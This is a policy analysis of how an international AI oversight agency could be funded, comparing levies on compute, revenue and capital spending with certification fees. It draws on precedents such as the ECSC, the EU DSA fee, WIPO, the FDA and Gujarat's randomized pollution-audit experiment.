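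Auditors and tax offices already check companies' revenue, and a levy set as a percentage of revenue tends to rise with inflation. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A levy of about 0.4 percent on the combined $135 billion would cover the example agency's budget. Both figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They also project a recent period over a whole year, so a fast-growing company has earned less than its annualized figure over the past twelve months. If the two companies' audited revenue turned out to be $90 billion, the rate would need to be 0.56 percent.

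It is hard to decide which part of a company's revenue comes from AI. A search company that adds a chatbot to a free product could classify all its income as advertising revenue. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use earns nothing from it directly, although inspectors may worry about that model most. The treaty could avoid both problems by basing the levy on the total revenue of any company that trains models above a compute threshold. As with dues based on market value, Alphabet would then owe far more than a specialist developer, so members would probably have to cap each company's bill.

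Profit would be a worse base for a levy than revenue because multinational companies can report profits in low-tax countries. The International Monetary Fund finds that data, patents and software make this easier, according to Nairametrics' *IMF* (2026). Stronger rules have begun to reduce such profit shifting. *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (Saadoun, 2026) cites an analysis of six large technology companies that earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024 but booked only 30 percent of their estimated taxes to foreign governments.

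A levy on capital spending could have the lowest rate. A 0.07 percent levy on the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 could raise $500 million. Listed companies publish their capital spending in their accounts, but the figure includes spending on ordinary cloud services. A company can also reduce the figure by leasing a data centre or moving one into a joint venture. Data centre owners would pass the levy on to cloud customers. The IMF finds that real investment has become more sensitive to tax rates, so a high levy might drive construction to other countries. A charge of $7 million on a $10 billion data centre probably would not.

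| Base | Yearly total | Charge needed for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁷ operations (assumed) | $10 million per 10²⁶ operations |
| AI chips sold | $300 billion (assumed) | 0.17%, or $50 on a $30,000 chip |
| Data-centre power | 30 gigawatts on average (assumed) | $1.90 per megawatt-hour |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $135 billion (reported, unaudited) | 0.37% |
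| Capital spending of four companies | $725 billion (planned) | 0.07% |

The most practical approach is to charge only companies whose compute exceeds a threshold, and to base the amount each one pays on its revenue. Developers near the threshold would still have a reason to underreport their compute, but the largest developers would be so far above it that underreporting slightly would gain them nothing.

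### Billing companies directly

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), created by a treaty that six countries signed in 1951, raised its own money from industry. Its executive, the High Authority, charged coal and steel producers a percentage of the average value of their output. It could set a rate of up to 1 percent itself, but needed a two-thirds majority of the member governments to go higher. The levy started at 0.3 percent in January 1953 and reached 0.9 percent that summer. This income made the High Authority creditworthy, and in 1954 the United States lent it $100 million.

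Producers found the European Coal and Steel Community's levy hard to avoid because steelworks are large and their output is easy to count. The Community's High Authority could add a surcharge to late payments, and national courts had to enforce its decisions. The six member governments had agreed to these terms before any company received a bill. An AI agency could easily copy the levy's formula, but persuading the United States and China to let their courts collect money for it would be much harder.

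The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate people harmed by oil spills from tankers, need less power over their members. A company pays if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year. Governments report the amounts, and the Funds invoice the companies. The members set the charge per tonne by dividing the estimated cost of claims and administration by the total tonnes received. In a year without major spills, the charge can be very small.

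Oil companies benefit in return because the arrangement spreads the cost of a disaster over the whole industry and makes stricter national laws less likely. Its weak point is that the Funds don't know whom to bill unless governments report who received oil, and some governments have reported late or not at all. An AI treaty should therefore let the agency estimate a company's revenue from published accounts when a government fails to report it. The United States stayed out of the current international fund and set up its own, financed largely by a tax on oil.

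### Letting states or a registry collect

Unitaid, an international organization that works to make treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper, gets part of its money from a levy on air tickets. France introduced the levy in July 2006, charging €1 for an economy flight within Europe and up to €40 for long-haul business class. Airlines add the levy to the fare and pay it to the government, which passes money on to Unitaid.

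The airline ticket levy was easy to collect because airlines already handled ticket taxes, and hard to avoid because a passenger who wants to leave from Paris has to use a Paris airport. Passengers changing planes didn't pay, so the airport had less reason to fear losing business to foreign hubs. But only about ten countries introduced the levy. A government that collects the money can also keep some of it, as France did when it later capped the amount that went to development and used the excess elsewhere.

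The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, received money from a levy on carbon credits without it first passing through any treasury. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a UN registry issued credits to projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. It transferred 2 percent of most new credits directly to the fund, and the World Bank sold them. Projects couldn't get their credits without giving up the 2 percent, so nobody had to bill them.

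The price of credits then fell from more than €10 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012, largely because European demand collapsed. The fund has raised a little over $200 million from credits, and it came to rely on donations from governments. An AI agency that issued licences for large training runs could withhold each licence until the developer paid, and would collect just as reliably. But its income would also disappear if developers stopped applying.

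A levy for an AI agency would be easier to negotiate if states collected it than if the agency billed companies directly. In the United States, a new tax needs an act of Congress, and many other parliaments are also reluctant to give up that power. The treaty could still limit what finance ministries do with the money by making each state owe the full amount, whether or not its companies have paid, so that a state that kept the proceeds would be in arrears.

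### How opponents stopped shipping's carbon charge

In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions. Ships using fuel that was too polluting would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. The rules would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

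Measuring the base was a minor problem, since large ships already report their fuel use to the IMO. The charge failed for political reasons. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it, and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). In October 2025, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year.

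That is still the latest vote on the charge. Members were due to reconsider adopting it on 4 December 2026, but the IMO gave that day to its regular environment committee instead. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations had raised a new legal objection, arguing that mandatory contributions fall outside the part of the pollution treaty that the plan would amend.

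The committee approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Under this text, companies could invest in projects to decarbonize shipping and keep the returns instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be the last to benefit, because shipowners would choose the profitable projects. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) reports that the rules are now expected to take effect in 2029 instead of 2027.

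AI developers could ask for a similar option and offer to spend the money on their own safety research. Some of that research would be useful, but the money would not pay the agency's inspectors. The founders of an AI agency should also write the power to charge into the original treaty, so that opponents can't later claim the agency lacks it.

Under the shipping rules, members that together hold half of the world's tonnage can also block an amendment to the pollution treaty by objecting. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the United States counted Liberia and Panama, which have two of the largest fleets, among its supporters in May. If an AI levy needed the consent of countries with half of the world's AI compute, the United States could probably stop it alone.

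### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union already charges American and Chinese technology companies for their own supervision. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets extra duties for online platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month, and the European Commission charges their providers a yearly fee.

The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year and divides that amount among the services, charging more for those with more users. No provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income (European Commission, 2023). The money can be spent only on supervision.

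Companies paid €54.8 million (about $63 million) in fees for 2025, all by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The fees charged a year earlier had brought in too much. The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

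Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills in court, and the EU's General Court annulled them in September 2025. The Commission had counted users with a method based partly on data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). It had attached the method to the individual bills, but the court held that such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of regulation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025).

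The court found nothing wrong with the companies' duty to pay. It left the bills in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, when 11 cases over the fee were pending. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has adopted the new act. Meta, Google, Amazon and TikTok are also challenging later bills, disputing how the Commission counts users and calculates profits across a corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

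An AI agency should expect the same lawsuits. It can prepare by putting the formula in the treaty, or in rules the treaty requires members to adopt, and by requiring companies to pay before they sue. Because companies kept paying, the EU's fee survived a court ruling against it.

The cap on the fee creates another problem. In The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025), a Meta spokesperson complains that loss-making companies pay nothing, however many users they have, and that the others have to pay more. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. If OpenAI recorded a loss, it would owe nothing under the rule Meta describes.

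The same cap would make it very hard to fund the example agency. At 0.05 percent of net income, the companies would need combined profits of $1 trillion a year to pay $500 million. A cap based on revenue would work much better, since a developer can lose money for years while it trains the most capable models.

### Current proposals to tax AI

Most proposals to tax AI are meant to support national budgets, not an international agency. At the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October 2026, a panel discussed whether governments should put special taxes on compute, energy or AI subscriptions. Adrian Brown of the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share the gains from AI, presented a scenario in which AI replaced 30 percent of workers in OECD countries within ten years. In that scenario, government revenue would fall by 3 to 4 percent, or about 8 percent if profits also moved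 abroad, according to Bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ หวั่นแรงงานถูกแทนที่ทำรายได้รัฐหด กำไรบิ๊กเทคกระจุกตัวไม่กี่ประเทศ* (2026).

The IMF has not proposed an AI tax. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, wrote on 15 October that tax systems should neither favour nor impede automation excessively, according to The Rio Times' *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (2026). In a note earlier in the year, IMF economists advised against taxing companies that replace workers with machines and recommended stronger taxes on individuals' income from capital, such as dividends.

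These arguments concern much larger sums than an agency needs, and none is a reason to oppose a levy of 0.4 percent. But if AI reduced income tax revenue, finance ministries would want to tax the same companies and might resist sharing the proceeds. A small levy for the agency would probably be easier to agree on before that happened.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a levy on the revenue of all companies that sell or operate AI models commercially in Europe, including foreign ones. A European fund would spend the money on culture. In return, developers would get protection from liability for training on material that anyone can find online, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. The European Parliament, however, has rejected the idea of a flat payment for a global training licence.

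Mensch's levy would go to artists' institutions, but an AI agency could use two of its features. The levy would apply wherever a developer sells its models, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. It would also give developers legal certainty in exchange for money, much as the oil funds do. An AI treaty could similarly offer developers a single set of tests that every member accepts. According to Saadoun, OpenAI and Anthropic have also floated higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI. But a company that supports a general tax may still oppose one that pays for inspectors to examine it.

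New York has come closest to charging frontier developers for oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. Under an Assembly version of the law, as summarized by BillTrack50, large frontier developers would register with the office and pay assessments to cover its administrative costs. How much each developer will owe is unconfirmed.

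### Depending on the industry's growth

An agency funded by a percentage of AI revenue would earn more when the industry grew, but it might have to recommend slowing that growth. The International Seabed Authority has a similar conflict of interest. It regulates mining on the deep seabed outside national waters and has to protect the marine environment there, but the law of the sea also makes it responsible for collecting payments from mining companies and sharing them among countries. Environmental groups argue that an organization expecting income from mining can't judge neutrally whether mining should start.

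The evidence from the Authority is limited. Companies and governments that explore the seabed pay it fees, but members' dues still cover much of its budget. It had not approved any commercial mining by the end of 2025, so nobody knows whether large royalty income would make it more lenient.

The ECSC offers some counterevidence. In 1980 Europe had far too much steel, so the European Commission, which had taken over from the High Authority, imposed production quotas that lasted until 1988. It did this even though the levy depended on the value of production. But the Commission had other income, and many steelmakers wanted the quotas because they kept prices up. An AI agency that called for a pause might have neither other income nor support from developers.

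The best protection is to fix the total raised and let the rate change, as the oil funds and the EU do. Members would approve a budget of $500 million, and the agency would divide it among developers by revenue. With industry revenue of $135 billion, the rate would be 0.37 percent. It would fall to 0.19 percent if revenue doubled and rise to 0.74 percent if revenue halved, but the agency would still collect $500 million. Developers would also watch each other for cheating, because every dollar one of them avoided would be added to the others' bills.

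The choice of base also affects how steady the levy's income is. If governments stopped all large training runs for six months, a fixed charge per operation would raise about half its usual amount that year. Developers' revenue would fall much less, because they could keep selling their existing models. Capital spending might fall sharply even without a pause. TNW's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* (2026) interprets a warning by Georgieva to mean that the financial system isn't ready for this spending not to pay off.

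### American resistance

The United States has the most developers to charge and has fought foreign taxes on its technology companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies' digital revenue after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Saadoun reports that the United States has also left negotiations on a UN tax treaty, which other governments could adopt in 2027. Many existing treaties let a government tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence in the country. African governments want the new treaty to also let a country tax foreign companies when customers there pay them.

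A coalition without the United States could charge for sales in its own markets. If customers in the countries behind the September 2026 statement accounted for a quarter of the $135 billion, a rate of about 1.5 percent would raise the whole $500 million. The EU's fee shows that American companies will pay a foreign regulator to stay in a large market, even while they sue it. The fee also applies to Chinese and European companies, which makes it harder to describe as a tax on Americans. But it is only about an eighth of the example agency's budget, and a larger charge could easily provoke tariffs.

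The United States might more easily accept a treaty that let each country decide how to raise its contribution. Congress could pay the $110 million due under the UN scale from general taxes or raise it with a 0.08 percent levy on the same two companies' revenue. New York's law suggests that American legislators will consider charging developers when the money goes to an American office. The agency would lose some independence, since Congress could still refuse to pay.

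### What users would pay

Developers would probably pass at least part of the levy on to their customers. The US State Department made this argument about shipping when it called the carbon charge a global tax on shipping and consumers. For AI, the amounts would be very small even if developers passed on the entire levy. A $20 monthly subscription would cost about 7 cents more, and a business that spends $1 million a year on AI would pay an extra $3,700.

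A rate of 1.5 percent in the coalition's markets would add 30 cents to the same subscription. Poorer users would notice the increase more than rich ones, but few people would cancel over it. Paperwork could burden a small developer more than the levy, which is a good reason to exempt companies below a revenue threshold. If the exempt companies earned 5 percent of the industry's revenue, the rate for the others would rise only from 0.37 to 0.39 percent.

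## Charging fees for certification

An AI agency could also charge developers a fee for testing their models and issue a certificate for each model that passes. It seems fair for the company that profits from a model to pay for checking it. The drawback is that the agency would be judging its own customers' products.

### From application to certificate

Before releasing a model, the developer would apply to the agency, name the exact version and describe its intended uses. The agency, or a private tester it had accredited, would plan the tests, run them and show the developer the findings. The developer could then fix any faults and ask for another test. At the end, the agency would issue or refuse a certificate.

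*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for private testers of this kind. A tester would record its plan before it began, which would make it harder to drop an awkward test later. It could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. Each certificate would cover only the version and uses the tester had examined, and an updated model would need a new review. Leading labs release a model about every two months on average, so each lab might need six certificates a year.

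Developers will pay for certificates only if they need them, and American laws differ on whether they do. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 under which testers can seek official designation, but no developer has to hire one. Connecticut's pilot scheme gives companies an incentive by letting those that pass use the result as evidence in civil cases. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months.

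An international agency can't keep uncertified models off the market by itself, so its members would have to ban their sale. Members would also have to accept the agency's certificate in place of their own tests, or developers would pay for the same testing several times.

### What the fee would have to be

Curl suggests members could require all leading AI companies to undergo audits by the agency. If 45 companies paid about $200,000 each, the agency would collect $9 million a year, which he rounds to $10 million. The $9 million is less than 2 percent of the example agency's budget and 6 percent of the $150 million it spends on testing.

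Curl points out that publicly traded companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If each of the 45 companies paid the agency that much, it would collect $99 million, about two-thirds of its testing costs.

But many of those companies may never build a model dangerous enough to need a certificate. If only ten developers paid, each would owe $15 million a year to cover the whole $150 million. If each released six models a year, that would be $2.5 million per certificate. Drug companies already pay more for a single review. In the 2025 financial year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.3 million for a full application with clinical data.

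Charging per certificate would make the agency's income unsteady. If the ten developers cut their releases from six a year to four, the agency would lose $50 million but would still have to pay its specialists. An annual fee avoids this problem and gives developers no financial reason to delay a safety update.

### How WIPO and the ITU charge fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, gets almost all its money from fees. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an inventor files one international application and can then seek patents in more than 150 countries. WIPO runs similar systems for trademarks and industrial designs.

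WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945 million Swiss francs over two years, or about $590 million a year at an assumed $1.25 to the franc. Fees supply 96 percent of this income, and patent fees alone supply 76 percent. Member states contribute only 35.2 million francs over the two years, less than 4 percent. A member in the highest regular contribution class pays about 1.1 million francs a year, so WIPO could easily keep operating if one member withheld its dues.

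WIPO's members still have control over it because they approve how it spends the fees. According to WIPO, they reviewed the 2026/27 budget sector by sector and requested changes as small as moving three performance indicators to another part of the document. Izquierdo reports that the United States wanted to remove every reference to the UN's development goals from the budget, but most countries that spoke disagreed, and the references stayed. An American threat to withhold dues would have had little effect, since WIPO barely needs the money.

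WIPO depends on its customers. Its latest forecast for patent fees is 26 million francs below the previous budget's, a drop equal to almost three-quarters of what all member states contribute. To protect itself, WIPO uses a cautious forecast and plans to spend less than it expects to earn. It has also tried to rely less on patents, but the share of income from trademark fees has changed little, from 16.9 percent in 2017 (IP-Watch, 2018) to an expected 18 percent in 2026/27.

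Depending on customers also affects what an organization focuses on. WIPO plans to spend more on marketing and customer relations, and its director general calls it unique among UN agencies in serving the private sector directly. Yet WIPO classes 23 percent of its planned spending as development work, much of which benefits people who will never file a patent. Members can therefore spend fee income on purposes that the payers didn't choose.

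However, WIPO is a poor guide to the risk that charging fees would make an agency lenient. It checks and publishes patent applications, but national and regional offices decide whether to grant the patents, so companies have little reason to want WIPO to be lenient. They would have more reason to want a lenient AI agency, because it would have to decide whether their products could go on sale.

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, charges for processing satellite filings. A government submits a filing for a planned satellite network, and the ITU publishes the details so that other countries can check for interference with their own networks. The charge depends on the type and complexity of the filing. Each member gets one free filing a year, and the ITU can cancel a filing if nobody pays for it.

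According to Curl, the ITU got 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget from activities that recover their costs, including satellite filings and publication sales. The current charges, and the share of that income that comes from satellite filings, are unconfirmed. Governments set the charges through the ITU's Council, so the fees cover some costs that members would otherwise pay but give the secretariat little independence.

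An AI agency could adapt the ITU's power to cancel for nonpayment by refusing to process an application until the developer had paid. It should be more careful about relying on fees as WIPO does. If developers' fees covered 96 percent of its budget, a slump in the industry would also threaten the funding for its inspectors.

### When companies choose their own examiners

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the risk of the securities they sold. If one agency refused the top rating, a bank could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on those ratings lost heavily when house prices fell.

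*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that provide stronger evidence than the crisis alone. One found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

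Consulting work can make the conflict of interest worse. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). An AI tester that also sold advice on fixing models would have a similar reason to keep its client happy.

Shipping has a system closer to product certification. Private companies called classification societies inspect ships and certify that they are sound, and many governments let them carry out official safety surveys. The shipowner chooses the society, pays it and can switch to another. The tanker *Erika* changed societies in 1998 and broke up off the French coast in December 1999, causing a large oil spill. French courts convicted RINA, the Italian society that had certified the ship, along with the oil company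 Total and others.

A single wreck can't show that the fee caused a bad inspection. But shipping has since made it harder for owners to gain by switching societies. When a ship changes societies, the leading ones have agreed to pass its list of outstanding repairs to the new one. European port authorities also inspect ships and publish how often they detain those certified by each society. An AI agency could publish a similar record for every tester it accredited, listing the serious faults that users later found in models the tester had passed.

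The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received them. The company had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to check its quality system for the European market. Between 1998 and 2008 the certifier visited eight times, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010.

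TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, so the case is weaker evidence about fees than about inspections. The certifier had not examined the company's purchase records or tested the implants, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to do so unless they saw signs of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie recommend Germany's TÜV inspection associations as a model for AI because they began in response to a boiler explosion in 1865 and now check products ranging from cars to medical devices. Their case for creating testers before a disaster is reasonable, but PIP shows that an experienced certifier can miss a fraud if its job is too narrow.

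### The experiment in Gujarat

These failures leave open whether changing how auditors are hired and paid makes them more honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid themselves.

The old system had safeguards that seem reasonable. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

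The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the pollution readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat readings back-checks.
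4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest the audits of the other plants were, the researchers also back-checked some of those plants near the end, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance.

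Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Too many readings still fell just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Limiting the weight of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

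The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An AI agency's tests would probably change developers' behaviour only if a bad result also had consequences for them.

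The researchers changed all the parts of the scheme at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomly assign it separately. They also paid for the audits with money raised for the study, so the experiment tested audits in which the plant neither chose nor paid its auditor, but not a pool that companies fund themselves.

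Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It is unconfirmed whether the permanent system works as well as the experiment did. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might weaken if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

An AI test is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Two laboratories can measure the same chemical with the same equipment, but testers don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If a second team got a different result, the first team might have been dishonest, or it might have worded its questions differently. The agency could back-check routine tests as Gujarat did, but for newer tests it would have to review the first team's records and repeat the original procedure exactly.

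### Drug companies pay the FDA

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviewing their products. These and similar fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating medicines for people. But a company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, and it gets no refund if the FDA rejects the drug.

Congress introduced the FDA's fees because companies and patients were waiting too long for drug reviews. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines in return. Within a decade, typical review times fell from roughly two years to a little over one, so patients could get useful drugs sooner.

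The evidence on safety is mixed. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than those it approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data, and the size of the effect is unconfirmed. In the same year, economists led by Tomas Philipson estimated that faster approvals had saved many more years of life than were lost to unsafe drugs. Both findings could be right, because a deadline can rush some decisions while most patients still gain from a quicker review.

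Neither study shows that the FDA approved drugs to please the companies paying the fees. The risk more likely comes from how the fees are renewed. The law authorizing them expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry. Companies can use these negotiations to push for faster reviews across the whole agency, even though they can't threaten to withhold an individual reviewer's pay. An AI agency should consult developers about how long tests take, but its members should set the fees and deadlines without the developers' consent.

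### Rules for an AI certificate

These cases suggest that letting a company choose its examiner is more dangerous than making it pay for the examination. An AI agency could therefore charge developers for testing if it chose the testers and controlled their pay.

In the example with ten developers, each would pay its $15 million into a common pool at the start of the year. The agency would publish the price of each type of test and assign a qualified tester. A developer could object to a tester that lacked the right skills or had a conflict of interest, but it could not pick the replacement. The fee would be the same whether the model passed or failed, even if the developer withdrew the application after seeing the first results.

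If accredited testers did all the work, the agency could spend $125 million of the pool on the original tests and $25 million on repeating a fifth of them. It should choose which tests to repeat after the first results are in, so that testers don't know whose work a second team will check. It could favor tests of models with the most dangerous capabilities, as long as every test had some chance of being repeated.

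Retesting after a failure is harder to price. If a developer paid the tester for each new attempt, the tester would earn more by finding more faults, but if retests were free, a careless developer could use up the testers' time by repeatedly submitting a poor model. The pool could cover one retest, and the developer could pay into it for any others. A different tester should do any retest, so that the first one gains nothing from a failure.

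About 30 percent of the plants in Gujarat's experiment filed no audit report in a given year, and the researchers suspected some of the dirtiest plants were avoiding the audit. A missing certificate should therefore have the same legal effect as a refused one.

These rules don't stop testers from hoping for jobs at the companies they examine. Kalkar and colleagues note that few people are qualified to evaluate AI, and that many of them share friends and professional networks with developers' staff. Assigning testers at random helps less when there are few to choose from. The agency also needs to make testers wait before joining a developer, and it should bar them from testing companies in which they own shares. It could have its own staff run the most sensitive tests, as the FDA does with drug reviews.

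### Two plans for a common pool

Under two recent proposals, companies would pay for testing through a fund that chooses the testers. Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Kalkar and colleagues proposed a similar one in November 2026, as part of a larger system for designating testers and reviewing their work.

| | AI Assessment Fund | Fund for independent verification organizations |
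|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Koivula and Tlaie | Kalkar and colleagues |
| Duty to pay | None, companies join by agreement | Legal duty |
| Amount | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million for each top company | Sliding scale based on the work required, with no figures |
| Who runs it | An independent nonprofit that takes advice from industry and civil society | A separately governed administrator within the oversight body |
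| Choice of tester | The fund selects | The administrator selects, with oversight from an independent committee |
| Main checks on testers | Eligibility rules and rotation after a set period | Quality reviews, conflict rules and loss of designation |

The first plan could start sooner because it needs no new law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding. Ten companies contributing $10 million to $50 million each would raise $100 million to $500 million, probably enough for the example agency's tests. But a company that disliked a result could leave the fund before the next payment. The 2025 proposal therefore protects testers from pressure by a single client better than it protects the fund from losing contributors.

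A long commitment would help. Meta initially put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust was irrevocable, so Meta couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. However, Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

Their own plan avoids this by making payment compulsory. It draws on the example of the body that oversees American auditors, which collects fees from public companies under federal law. Neither companies nor testers could help govern the fund, and a public body would approve its budget and fees. The administrator would pay testers for completing agreed stages of the work, without needing to see their findings. This is the better model for a permanent agency, although developers could delay it for years by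 opposing the necessary laws.

Under the plan, testers would bid for work, and the administrator would compare the prices of those that were technically qualified. This is a risk because competition can push the price of an audit below the cost of doing it, as it did in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues warn against choosing on price alone, but a fixed price for each kind of test would be safer, because testers could then compete only on quality.

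Rotating auditors, which Koivula and Tlaie recommend, is also not enough by itself. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could work for the same plant, and false reports were still common. When a client picks the next auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in business. Rotation would work better if the fund also chose the replacement, as both plans allow.

Neither plan explains how to assign testers across rival countries. A Chinese developer might refuse to show an unreleased model to an American company, and an American developer might refuse to show one to a Chinese company. The agency could offer testers from several neutral countries and pick one at random, or bring staff from different countries to a secure site that it controlled.

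### Whether fees would favour the largest developers

A flat $15 million fee would be about 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $65 billion a year, but 30 percent for a start-up that earns $50 million. The large developer might welcome a high fee if it kept new competitors out.

The fee matters less for a company that trains its own frontier models. In the earlier levy example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million, so the fee would add 11 percent to the cost of that run. That is a significant expense, but the cost of compute would already have kept most start-ups out. The fee is a bigger threat to companies that adapt someone else's model, because they can operate with much less money. Requiring a full certificate for every adapted version would put many of them out of business.

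The agency could certify the original model once and test an adapted version only if the changes created a serious new risk. It could also charge larger developers more. If five large developers paid $27 million each and five small ones paid $3 million each, the fees would still total $150 million. WIPO already cuts some patent fees by 90 percent for certain applicants from poorer countries, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application.

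Small companies can build dangerous models, so a discounted fee should not mean less testing. The tester should still receive the full price from the pool, with larger developers covering the difference. This makes the larger developers' fees partly a levy, which governments may need to authorize as a tax if their courts hold that a fee can't exceed the cost of the service.

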